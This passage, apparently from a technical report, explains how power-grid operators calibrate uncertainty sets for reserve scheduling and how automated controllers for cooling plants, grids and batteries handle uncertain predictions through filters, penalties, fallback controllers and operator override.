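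The loss can also measure how bad a failure is, which an ordinary chance constraint does not. Suppose the forecast error can never exceed 2,000 MW and the operator wants the average shortfall to be at most 5 MW. With 999 past half-hours, the correction adds 2,000/1,000, or 2 MW, so the average past shortfall must be about 3 MW or less. The operator therefore needs a long record to limit losses that are rare but very large.

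This guarantee, like the coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction, holds only on average over possible records. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to medical images with a target loss of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a single calibration can easily miss its target by a percentage point.

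### Learning the shape, then choosing the size

Stratigakos and colleagues apply this idea to reserve scheduling. They take the grid into account only when choosing the size of the set, not when training the neural networks that learn its shape.

The shape comes from a score that measures how unusual an outcome would be. If $y$ is the output of all the wind farms and $x$ is what the operator knows beforehand, the score is

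$$s(x,y)=\big\lVert M(x)^{-1}\,(y-f(x))\big\rVert .$$

One network gives the point forecast $f(x)$, and another gives the matrix $M(x)$, which describes the typical size of the errors and how they correlate under the current conditions. The prediction set contains every outcome with a score of at most $\rho$, so $\rho$ controls its size. For a single wind farm, the set is the point forecast plus or minus $\rho$ times the typical error.

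Training minimises the score of the actual outcomes plus $\log|\det M(x)|$. As in the log-likelihood described earlier, the second term stops the network from always predicting huge errors.

The double bars stand for a way of combining the farms' scaled errors into one number, which determines the set's outline. Adding their absolute values gives a diamond, taking the largest gives a box, and taking the square root of the sum of squares gives an ellipse. Suppose one outcome has scaled errors of 2 and 0 at two farms, and another has 1.5 at both. With the diamond, the outcomes score 2 and 3, so the shared error counts as more unusual. With the box, they score 2 and 1.5, so it counts as less unusual. Adding the diamond and box scores gives 4 and 4.5, and the resulting set looks much like an ellipse but has straight edges, which keep the scheduling problem linear.

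To choose the size, the program searches between zero and the size that conformal prediction would give for coverage:

1. Try the size halfway between the current lower and upper ends of the search.
2. For each past period, check whether the outcome lies inside the set. If it does, the schedule cannot have broken a limit. If it doesn't, calculate the schedule and test it against the actual forecast error.
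3. Also count a violation if any larger size already tried broke a limit in the same period.
4. If there are few enough violations, make this size the new upper end. Otherwise, make it the new lower end.

With 1,500 past periods and a 5% target, the search allows 74 violations. It takes at most ten rounds and therefore at most 15,000 trial schedules, all calculated in advance. In practice it needs far fewer, because many outcomes lie inside the set. Stratigakos and colleagues credit Hou and Roald with a similar method, which tunes one safety parameter for a chance-constrained schedule but uses an ellipse that does not adapt to the weather.

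### Results on two test grids

The test scheduled energy and reserve 15 minutes ahead. The program sets each generator's output, its upward and downward reserve, and the share of each wind farm's error it will cover. Reserve and line limits must hold for every wind error in the set. Demand is fixed and the generators are already running. The inputs are the last three wind measurements and an hourly forecast issued several hours earlier.

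Stratigakos and colleagues used a modified five-node grid with two wind farms and a standard 73-node test system, IEEE RTS-GMLC, with 120 lines and four wind farms. They trained on 5,000 periods from early 2020, calibrated on the next 1,500 and tested on 4,500 later ones. They tried four set shapes and six accepted risks from 5% to 30%, averaging 17.5%. The table converts their average results into the same form.

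| Grid | Size chosen by | Outcomes outside the set | Periods with a broken limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus | Coverage | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| 5-bus | Broken limits | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| RTS-GMLC | Coverage | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| RTS-GMLC | Broken limits | 40.5% | 14.4% |

Schedules based on coverage exceeded the reliability target by 11.5 percentage points on the small grid and 13.5 on the large one. Decision-based calibration reduced the excess to 3.2 and 3.1 points. Coverage required values of $\rho$ that were on average 1.76 times as large as those from decision-based calibration on the small grid and 1.92 times as large on the large one.

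The larger sets also cost more. When each method used its cheapest shape, coverage-based calibration cost $0.93 to $1.89 more per 15-minute period on the small grid and $2,880 to $4,960 more on the large one, depending on the accepted risk.

On the large grid, the cheapest decision-based shape was the ellipse, but it fell short of its reliability target by an average of 1.8 points when the accepted risk was 15% or less. The combined diamond and box met every target but cost $209 to $856 more than the ellipse. It still cost at least about $2,000 less per period than coverage-based calibration. However, the reported cost includes heavy penalties for wind power the program curtails and reserve requirements it cannot meet. Large sets are more likely to trigger the reserve penalty, so part of the difference may not be money an operator would actually spend. The reported cost also excludes what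 the operator would pay to correct the additional broken limits.

The finite-sample correction adds less than 0.1 points with 1,500 periods, so it explains little of the remaining 3.2-point excess on the small grid, although Stratigakos and colleagues attribute the excess to it. Coverage was also above its target, by 2.0 points on the small grid and 4.2 on the large one, so the test period was probably easier to forecast than the calibration period. A harder test period could have left the schedules short of their targets.

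The benefit may also be smaller at the risk levels that system operators use. On the large grid, the ratio between the two sizes fell from 2.08 at a 30% risk to 1.78 at 5%. Swissgrid's limit, for example, is 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the strictest target in the experiment. At that level, the chosen size would need to have no violations in 1,500 past periods, so a single bad period could determine the result.

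### Why the formal guarantee does not carry over

Conformal risk control requires that enlarging the uncertainty set never increases the loss. Stratigakos and colleagues point out that this does not always hold when the loss measures broken limits, because the optimisation produces a different schedule for each set size.

Suppose a small set leads the program to hold all its reserve at a gas plant near a city. A larger set requires more reserve than that plant can provide, so the program holds some of the reserve at a plant behind a busy line. A forecast error outside both sets might be harmless under the first schedule but overload the line under the second.

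The last step of the proof then fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each size with the largest loss at that size or any larger one, but this can make the sets much too large. Stratigakos and colleagues apply this correction only across the sizes their search tries. They found that violations usually fell consistently, or almost consistently, as the set grew over the range that mattered. Their reliability results are therefore experimental evidence without a formal guarantee.

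Two papers from 2026 offer weaker guarantees for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) considers an operator who chooses among $m$ fixed sizes using $n$ past periods, and shows that the expected loss exceeds its target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For ten sizes and 1,500 periods, this is about 4 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor, which is almost as large as a 5% target. Reducing it to half a point would take about 92,000 periods, or more than two and a half years of 15-minute data.

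*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one more period to the data barely changes the result. A loss that never rises with size ensures stability, but procedures without such a loss can also be stable, and the paper shows how to estimate their stability and include it in the guarantee.

A simpler solution is to check the chosen size on new data. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, reverse the usual procedure by fixing the size first and then estimating its risk:

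$$\text{estimated risk}=\frac{\ell_1(\lambda)+\dots+\ell_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}.$$

On average, this estimate is at least as high as the true expected loss. This holds even if the loss doesn't fall as the set grows, because these data aren't used to choose the size. An operator could choose the size using half of the records and estimate the risk using the other half. If the chosen size led to 80 broken limits in 1,500 fresh periods, the estimated risk would be 81/1,501, or 5.4%. An operator who changed the size in response would need more fresh data to check the new size.

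Zhou and Zhu also give a bound for a single set of records, which holds with a chosen confidence if the periods are independent. At 95% confidence and with 1,500 periods, it adds about 3.7 points to the estimate. If the loss is just whether a limit was broken, ordinary binomial statistics would add only about one point. Real forecast errors cluster in time, so both margins would be too small.

Zhou and Zhu repeat the estimate for many sizes and also estimate regret, which is how much more a schedule costs than the best one in hindsight. An operator can then see what each level of protection costs before choosing one. This is useful when nobody has stated the acceptable risk as an exact probability.

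### Training the forecaster through the decision

Another approach keeps the coverage target but shapes the set to suit the decision. Many different sets contain 90% of outcomes, and some lead to cheaper decisions than others. In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to find sets that lower the decision's cost.

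In each training step, the program splits a small batch of past days in two and uses one part to set the size of the prediction sets by conformal prediction. For each day in the other part, it calculates the robust decision and what that decision would have cost given the actual outcome. It then works backwards through the optimisation and the conformal step to find how a small change in each network weight would affect the cost, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network can therefore learn to be more precise where errors are expensive than where they are not. After training, a final conformal calibration on separate data restores the coverage guarantee.

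The uncertainty sets tested were boxes, ellipses and a more flexible kind defined by a partially input-convex neural network. The network's score is built so that the set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The network can approximate any convex set, and standard solvers can still handle the robust decision problem.

Yeh and colleagues had earlier proposed testing the approach on both grid scheduling and battery trading. The 2024 experiments cover battery trading and a financial portfolio. Each day, a battery operator predicts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices and decides when to charge and discharge. The battery holds one unit of energy, starts half full, can charge at up to 0.5 units an hour and discharge at up to 0.2, and loses 10% of the energy it takes in. The cost to minimise is

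$$\sum_{t=1}^{24}\Big[p_t\,(c_t-d_t)+0.1\,(b_t-0.5)^2+0.05\,(c_t^2+d_t^2)\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is the price, $c_t$ and $d_t$ are the amounts charged and discharged, and $b_t$ is the energy stored. The second term rewards keeping the battery near half full so that it can also serve other markets. The third discourages fast charging and discharging, which wears the battery out. The data are 2,189 days of prices from 2011 to 2016 in PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States.

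The uncertain prices affect only the cost, so a bad forecast can lose money but cannot violate the battery's limits. The experiment therefore tests whether decision-aware training lowers the cost of decisions, not whether it keeps a grid secure.

The baselines all train a forecaster first and make decisions afterwards:

- The closest comparison uses the same networks as the new method but trains them on standard forecasting losses.
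- A method by Sun and colleagues trains a point forecast and then a separate model of how large its errors will be.
- The method by Johnstone and Cox puts an ellipse of the same shape and size around every point forecast.

Every baseline also received a final conformal calibration, so the comparison was between sets with the same target coverage.

### Battery results, with and without distribution shift

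Yeh and colleagues first split the days at random, which makes the training and test data exchangeable. They tried target coverages of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% and repeated each test ten times. The new training method gave lower average costs than the baselines for every set shape and every target, and coverage stayed close to the target. It also reduced the cost of the worst days. The flexible sets did up to 42% better than the best baseline box and up to 209% better than the best baseline ellipse.

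An improvement of more than 100% is possible because a profit counts as a negative cost. A trader who considers a very wide range of prices may see no trade that is sure to make money and leave the battery almost idle. The cost is then close to zero, so even a modest profit looks like a large percentage improvement. The consistent ranking of the methods is better evidence than the size of these percentages.

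In the second test, which was closer to real use, the models were trained on prices up to October 2015 and then traded until the end of 2016, when prices were generally lower and less variable. The new method still had the lowest costs, but coverage fell below its target because the old and new data were no longer exchangeable. Less variable prices should be easier to cover, so the likely cause is that prices had moved away from the models' predictions. Coverage tended to be worse for the ellipses and flexible sets than for the boxes. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the more expressive shapes had fitted the earlier prices too closely.

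Training through the decision is slow because the program has to solve an optimisation problem for every example. For the box, one pass through the data took 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for ordinary training. For the flexible set, a pass took 33 seconds, so the maximum of 100 passes would take just under an hour. That is manageable for one battery, but a national grid has thousands of lines and generators. Training through the decision also sometimes got stuck in poor solutions, so the team started from models that had already been through ordinary training.

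In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of training with conformal risk control. They note that adjusting a finished model to meet a risk limit can make its average performance much worse, because the model was trained without that limit. Their method includes the limit in training. In a battery-storage test, it gave higher average profits than adjusting the model afterwards, while still controlling the risk of large losses.

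The paper also answers a question that Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open, which is how to control the average of the worst losses instead of the average of all losses. This measure, called conditional value-at-risk, suits an operator who can tolerate many small shortfalls but not a few huge ones. For a loss $X$, the average of the worst 5% is

$$\min_t\left\{t+\frac{E[\max(X-t,\,0)]}{0.05}\right\}.$$

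If the operator fixes $t$ in advance using other data, the expression becomes an ordinary average, and a version of the earlier rule can control it. Each period's loss must only rise or only fall as decisions become bolder, but the direction can differ between periods. A battery meets this condition because a larger trade loses more on a bad day and earns more on a good one. This approach does not solve the problem with grid schedules, where the loss in a single period can rise and then fall.

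### When the grid, prices or decision rule change

A coverage guarantee concerns only the forecast. If a line goes out of service, wind errors stay the same and a 95% set still contains 95% of outcomes. If the operator can find a new schedule that keeps the changed grid within its limits for every outcome in the set, the risk of breaking a limit remains at most 5%.

A decision-calibrated set offers no such protection when the grid changes, because the broken limits were counted on the old grid. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that risk-control methods often give their guarantees for a fixed decision rule. In the RTS-GMLC results, 40% of outcomes fell outside the decision-based sets, but only 14% of periods had a broken limit. The difference comes from outcomes that broke no limits even though the schedule wasn't designed for them. If the grid changed so that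 every outcome outside the set broke a limit, the violation rate could rise from 14% to 40%. With coverage-based sets, it could rise only from 4% to 13%.

Even a change in fuel prices could affect reliability. If gas becomes more expensive at one plant, the program may move reserve to another, and the same wind errors would then load different lines.

Training through the decision carries less risk of this kind. Yeh and colleagues keep the final coverage step, so changing the battery or the decision rule does not affect how often prices fall inside the set. Such a change may remove the cost advantage, because the network learned which errors were expensive for the old battery, and restoring it would require retraining the network. A change in how prices behave is more serious because it also undermines the coverage.

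The sets of Stratigakos and colleagues are easier to recalibrate. The operator can keep the forecasting networks unchanged and replay past wind errors on a model of the new grid, without waiting for new data. For a planned outage, the operator could do this beforehand. After a sudden failure there may not be time, so it would be safer to use the larger, coverage-based size until the search finishes.

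### Why some prefer a general-purpose forecast

A system operator may use the same wind forecast to buy reserve, set line margins and plan maintenance, and a battery owner may use it to trade. A calibrated forecast can serve all these uses, whereas an uncertainty set fitted to one task may be too small for another. Yeh and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' argument that keeping prediction separate from uncertainty calibration is convenient, but conclude from the battery results that it is expensive.

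A general forecast also makes it clearer who is responsible for errors. If its 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, the forecaster is at fault. If a decision-calibrated schedule breaks too many limits, the cause could be the weather model, the grid model, the prices or the optimisation.

Stratigakos and colleagues keep the shape of the set separate from the decision, partly so that the set keeps a probabilistic meaning. Their method can also take a point forecast from an outside supplier and learn only the pattern of its errors. The same shape could then have one size for coverage, which anyone can check against the outcomes, and a smaller size for each scheduling task. This gives a scheduler much of the saving without a new forecasting model for each task, though each task needs its own calibration whenever the grid changes.

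## How automated controllers act cautiously when they are uncertain

Reserves and uncertainty sets protect a power system against errors in forecasts of demand and weather. An automated controller, such as one that runs a battery or a cooling plant, can also mispredict the effects of its own actions. Its predictions are least reliable for settings that nobody has tried. When a prediction is uncertain, the controller can reject the action, penalize it relative to safer ones, hand control to a simpler system or run a slower, more exact calculation.

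Many of these programs use reinforcement learning. They take actions, observe the results and adjust their choices to earn the highest total reward over time. The reward might be higher when energy use is lower, for example.

### Dropping actions with uncertain outcomes

Suppose a controller has to keep a plant's cooling water at or below a temperature limit $u$. For each possible action $a$, its model predicts a temperature $\mu_a$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The controller keeps the action only if

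$$\mu_a+\alpha\,\sigma_a\le u .$$

With a limit of 8°C and $\alpha=2$, an action with a predicted temperature of 7.0°C and a standard deviation of 0.3°C scores 7.6°C, so the controller keeps it. Another action has a lower predicted temperature of 6.5°C but a standard deviation of 1.0°C, so it scores 8.5°C and the controller rejects it. The term $\alpha\sigma_a$ works like the safety margin on a power line, except that it varies by action.

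*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that used this rule to run the cooling plants of large buildings. At each step, the program sampled 100,000 combinations of settings and tested them against 24 limits on the plant's future condition. It calculated the standard deviation from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks.

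If errors are normally distributed and the standard deviation is correct, $\alpha=2$ allows only actions with at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. But disagreement between networks doesn't include ordinary noise in the data, so the true risk is probably higher.

In unfamiliar conditions, the standard deviations may all grow, and every action may fail the filter's test. The controller then needs a fallback. In the building trials, control went back to the plant's existing rules when no action was safe, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

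### Marking down risky actions

A controller can instead score each action by its expected gain minus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(a)=E[\text{gain}_a]-k\,\sigma_a .$$

Suppose a controller scores each action by its average saving in pounds minus $k$ times the standard deviation. Action A saves £12 on average with a standard deviation of £10, and action B saves £9 with a standard deviation of £2. With $k=1$, A scores 2 and B scores 7, so the controller picks B. With $k=0.2$, A scores 10 and B scores 8.6, so it picks A. The choice switches at $k=0.375$.

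If savings follow a bell curve, an action will save more than its score 84% of the time at $k=1$ and 58% of the time at $k=0.2$. An operator can therefore use $k$ to choose how much risk to accept, but only if the model is calibrated. If the model estimated A's standard deviation as £2 instead of £10, A would score 10 even at $k=1$ and be chosen.

Another weakness of the penalty is that a large enough expected gain can outweigh any risk. An action that saves £60 on average with a standard deviation of £40 scores 20 at $k=1$ and easily beats B, but it has a 6.7% chance of losing money, compared with about 1 in 300,000 for B. A score therefore works better for costs, which an operator can average over many days, than for safety limits.

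Luo and colleagues combined the two methods. Their program first dropped actions that might break a limit, then chose among the rest by predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it reversed the sign of the penalty to favour uncertain actions and collect data about them. The filter still applied, so the program experimented only with actions it predicted would stay within the limits.

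A controller can also respond to risk by trading less of the battery's energy. In their work on risk-controlled training, Yeh and colleagues multiply the battery's whole plan for the day by a single factor, chosen to limit the average of the worst losses.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google reported an early case of direct control with an uncertainty filter. From 2016, a program recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the program could achieve similar savings without manual work.

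*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It calculated a confidence level for each of billions of possible actions and dropped those with low confidence.

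Several other safeguards did not depend on the program's confidence. The program checked its chosen actions against safety limits that the operators had defined. The data centre's control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the program broke a safety limit, the plant moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its conventional rules. Google also kept the program within a narrow range of operating conditions, which reduced the possible savings.

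The reported improvement in cooling efficiency was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Over that time, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Both percentages are relative to the plant's own past performance. Google did not report a side-by-side trial, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the improvement.

Gamble and Gao do not give the confidence threshold or explain how the program calculated confidence. They report no test of calibration, such as whether actions with 90% confidence turned out well nine times in ten. They also do not report how many actions the filter dropped or how often operators took back control. The system ran for months in several data centres with all its safeguards in place, but nobody outside Google can tell how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

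### Trials in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a building-management company, on the trials that Luo and colleagues describe. The trials took place at a university cooling plant that served several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Commercial buildings are harder to control than data centres because their cooling demand changes with the number of people inside.

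During a three-month trial at each site, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller alternated running the plant, usually daily. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI system used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the savings compared with a typical plant might be larger.

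The AI system saved the most in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather the equipment ran close to its maximum, which left fewer choices. The AI system stayed within the temperature and flow limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits, partly because the team had set some of the limits too tight.

This is better evidence than Google's because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season. But Luo and colleagues did not have time to test the system with individual parts removed, so they could not separate the effect of the uncertainty filter from that of the other safeguards. The economics survey counts the trials as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing that the system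 was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the AI system is too uncertain. It takes over if the uncertainty score for the AI system's chosen action reaches a threshold.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests this rule in simulation. A reinforcement-learning program runs generators, batteries and voltage equipment on local electricity networks. Several neural networks each predict the full distribution of future rewards for an action, and the uncertainty score measures how much these distributions differ. The fallback is a conventional optimisation that finds the cheapest settings for the current hour within the electricity network's limits.

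Zhang sets the threshold from cases in which the AI system did badly:

1. Run the AI system in simulated conditions that it did not train on, and find the moments where it did much worse than a reference controller.
2. Record the uncertainty score at each of these moments.
3. Choose a threshold that misses only a set share of them, such as 10%.

The main test used a European low-voltage network with 907 nodes. Under one setting of the penalties for breaking limits, the AI system's operating cost was about 6% higher than that of an offline optimisation. The optimisation broke no limits, while the AI system's voltage violations totalled 0.007 of the nominal voltage and its overloads totalled 3.2 percentage points.

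Zhang then tested the handover rule on new episodes. With a threshold set to miss 10% of the bad cases, the fallback took over in 75.8% of episodes, which removed 94.0% of the AI system's excess penalties for broken limits and recovered 90.7% of its lost reward. With a threshold set to miss 20%, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess penalties. Handing over the same number of episodes at random would have removed roughly 61.5% of the penalties, so the score helped to find the dangerous episodes.

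Still, a controller that hands over control in most episodes adds little. Zhang tested unusual conditions, such as surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and false sensor readings, so handovers would probably be rarer in ordinary service. The learned controller's main advantage is speed, and an operator who has time to run the optimisation every hour may not need it. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (2026), a study of battery trading, also supports using optimisation. In that study, a standard reinforcement-learning method did worse than predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan from the latest forecasts, although both had the same information. The study used rules, not an uncertainty estimate, to block actions.

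Zhang also finds that unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous. Simple statistical detectors recognised unfamiliar conditions almost as well as the uncertainty score did, but their scores had little or no useful relation to how badly the AI system performed. The uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with excess penalties, where 1 is a perfect match. A threshold on unfamiliarity alone would therefore take control away from the AI system in many harmless episodes and leave it in control in some harmful ones.

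The handover can also come too late. Suppose the AI system empties a battery in the afternoon and becomes uncertain only when the evening peak arrives. The fallback controller takes over with no stored energy and may have no safe action left. Faulty sensors cause a similar problem if both controllers rely on them.

### Checking doubtful cases with a full power-flow calculation

The N-1 checks described earlier can use a full power-flow calculation, which solves for every voltage and current after each component failure. This is accurate but slow when there are many combinations of failures. A learned model can screen the combinations quickly and send the doubtful ones to the full calculation.

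Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, do this with GridFM, a neural network that trained on many simulated states of power grids. If $\hat L$ is a line's predicted loading as a share of its limit, the program flags the line when

$$\hat L+\hat q>1 .$$

Conformal prediction sets the margin $\hat q$ separately for each line and each number of simultaneous failures. A line with a predicted loading of 0.93 and a margin of 0.10 is flagged, even though the model predicts no overload.

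The team simulated up to five simultaneous failures on two standard test grids. For the results in the table, the larger grid's model was trained on one or two failures at a time, and the smaller grid's model was trained only on single failures. The standard quick method is a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage changes.

| Grid and method | Share of overloads found | Share of flags that were real overloads |
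|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes, standard quick method | 80.1% | 10.2% |
| 118 nodes, learned model without margin | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| 118 nodes, learned model with margin | 93.1% | 32.5% |
| 24 nodes, standard quick method | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| 24 nodes, learned model without margin | 19.9% | 7.1% |
| 24 nodes, learned model with margin | 52.1% | 13.1% |

On the larger grid, the margin raised the share of overloads detected to 93.1% but also caused more false alarms. A false alarm only leads to an extra calculation, whereas an overload that the model misses never reaches the full calculation. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis say that the share detected must be close to 100%, so even their better result is too low.

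On the smaller grid, the model with a margin still missed nearly half the overloads. The calibration data used to set the margins included multiple failures, so a lack of such data does not explain the misses. More likely, the 90% coverage applied to all line loadings, most of them harmless, and the misses fell mainly on overloaded lines. This is the difference between marginal and conditional calibration described earlier. A model trained on one to five failures found 96.6% of the overloads on the same grid, so better training data helped more than adding a margin did.

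On the larger grid, the learned model took 0.36 milliseconds per case and the full calculation took 6.73. The model was about 18 times as fast, partly because it ran on a graphics processor and the full calculation ran on an ordinary one. Checking flagged cases with the full calculation reduces this advantage. If an operator screens 10,000 cases and the model flags 2,000, screening takes 3.6 seconds and checking takes 13.5, compared with 67 seconds to calculate every case in full. The combined process is about four times as fast.

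### Trading energy when the forecast may be wrong

A battery owner who sells energy now cannot sell it later at a better price. Computer scientists call a method for such problems an online algorithm, because it must decide before all the data are available. They judge it by the ratio between its result and the best result possible in hindsight, where a ratio of 1 is perfect.

An algorithm that uses forecasts has two such ratios. Its consistency, $\eta$, is the worst ratio when the forecast is right. Its robustness, $\gamma$, is the worst ratio whether or not the forecast is right. Following the forecast closely improves consistency but makes robustness worse. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, use the forecast's stated reliability to choose between them. If the forecast is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, their algorithm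 minimises

$$(1-\delta)\,\eta+\delta\,\gamma .$$

In a simplified example, a battery holds 1 MWh, which the owner can sell now for £100. The forecast price for later is £200, but if the forecast is wrong, the price will fall to £50. The owner sells a share $x$ now and the rest later. If the forecast is right, the owner earns $200-100x$, compared with a best possible income of £200. If it is wrong, the owner earns $50+50x$, compared with a best possible £100. The table gives the value of $x$ that minimises the formula.

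| Stated chance that the forecast is wrong | Share sold now | Ratio if the forecast is right | Ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 19% | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| 40% | 35% | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| 50% or more | 50% | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Under the formula, the owner waits to sell when the forecast is confident and sells part of the energy at once when it is doubtful. An owner who cared only about average income would keep all the energy unless the chance of error exceeded two-thirds. The formula leads to more cautious choices because it measures regret against the best choice in each case.

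The rule fails if the stated reliability is wrong. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) calculate how much such an error costs in a rent-or-buy problem. Suppose a network company needs a mobile battery while it repairs a damaged line. It can hire one for £2,000 a day or buy one for £100,000, so buying is cheaper if the repair takes more than 50 days. Without a forecast, the company can hire for 50 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight.

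Now suppose that a model gives a probability $v$ that the repair will take more than 50 days, and that its stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most $\beta$. If $v$ is above about 80%, the rule of Shen and colleagues is to buy after

$$50\sqrt{\frac{1-v+\beta}{v+\beta}}\ \text{days.}$$

For $v=0.95$ and perfect calibration, the company should buy after 11 or 12 days, and its expected cost is at most 1.44 times the best possible. If the probabilities may be off by five percentage points, it should wait about 16 days, and the bound rises to 1.73.

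Shen and colleagues also show that a calibrated probability can be more useful here than a conformal interval. If the chance of a long repair is 85%, a 90% prediction set has to include both a long and a short repair, so it doesn't help the company decide what to do. The company can still use the probability to decide to buy after 21 days.

Many other algorithms let the user decide how much to trust the forecast. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) criticises this design because the user has to either know how reliable the forecast is or pick a value arbitrarily. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to a large electricity customer that must buy a fixed amount of energy by a deadline and pays an extra charge on its largest single purchase. The customer can use day-ahead prices to decide when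 to buy, but buying everything in the hour with the lowest forecast price would make the extra charge very high.

The algorithm follows the suggested purchases only while the accumulated cost of doing so stays within a budget. It also buys when the actual price is low enough, and it caps each purchase. A simple average of the suggested plan and a cautious plan works less well because it copies a fixed share of the suggested plan's peak, however bad that plan is.

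Bibbens and colleagues simulated 1,000 purchasing periods in each of four American grid regions, using past prices at 15-minute intervals. On average, the algorithm's cost was within about 20% of the best possible. When set to place high trust in the day-ahead prices, it performed almost the same as following them blindly, because they were good forecasts. The protection against bad forecasts therefore brought little visible benefit in these tests.

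The worst-case guarantee is much weaker than the average result. With the main experiment's settings and a medium level of trust, the published formula limits the cost to about 206 times the lowest possible cost. Even the worst purchasing plan would cost at most 288 times the lowest possible cost if prices stayed within the assumed range. The guarantee rules out unlimited losses but is of little use to a finance director.

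*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that algorithms with the best possible balance of consistency and robustness can lose most of the benefit of a forecast when it is only slightly wrong. An interval forecast should reduce this problem, because small errors stay inside the interval.

The gain from using uncertainty estimates can be small. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (Fernández-Zapico, Hofman and Salazar, 2025) simulated a car-charging site with solar panels and a battery for 280 days. Operating costs were 1% lower with a controller that planned for a range of conformal forecasts than with one that used point forecasts, but 11% higher than with one that had perfect forecasts. Uncertainty estimates thus recovered only a small part of the money lost to forecast errors. Because the effects of overestimates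 and underestimates on operating cost partly cancel over many days, the gain could be larger where an error can break a safety limit.

### A model can be confident where it is ignorant

All these methods depend on the model's uncertainty being high when the model is likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues found a case that shows how this can fail. Their first training data came from the rule-based controller, which hardly ever changed some of its settings. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the state of the plant, and often made no use of the settings. They still predicted past data well, because settings that hardly ever changed explained little of the variation in energy use, but a controller needs accurate predictions of what happens when it changes them. An ensemble's uncertainty may stay low in such a case, because its networks can all make the same mistake,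 as in the heatwave example earlier.

One response is to test the model against known physics. Luo and colleagues raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5°F in the model and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. Networks that received only the inputs relevant to each prediction passed these tests more often. The researchers also favoured training data from periods of AI control, when the settings varied more.

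Another approach, used by Zhang, is to add a training term that rewards differences between the networks' predictions, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. This can raise the uncertainty score where data are scarce, but the score is still not a probability. Zhang has to set a new threshold for each trained model because the same score can mean different things in different models.

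Neither remedy covers a danger that nobody thought to test. Google's two layers of safety checks help here because they can stop an action no matter how confident the program is. However, they only enforce limits that someone has written down. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a violation but struggled to list every limit in advance.

### An optimiser seeks out the model's mistakes

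A model can be well calibrated over all possible actions and still be wrong about the one the controller chooses. Suppose 100,000 actions would each save exactly 5%, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest prediction will be about 9.4%, and the controller will choose that action because the model overestimated its savings the most. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller in practice.

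The same thing can happen to a safety filter. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions would break a limit and the filter catches 99% of them. That leaves 20 unsafe actions among 98,000 safe ones, so a random choice would be unsafe about once in 4,900 times. But running equipment closer to its limits often saves energy. If the 20 unsafe actions are also the cheapest, the controller will pick one of them every time.

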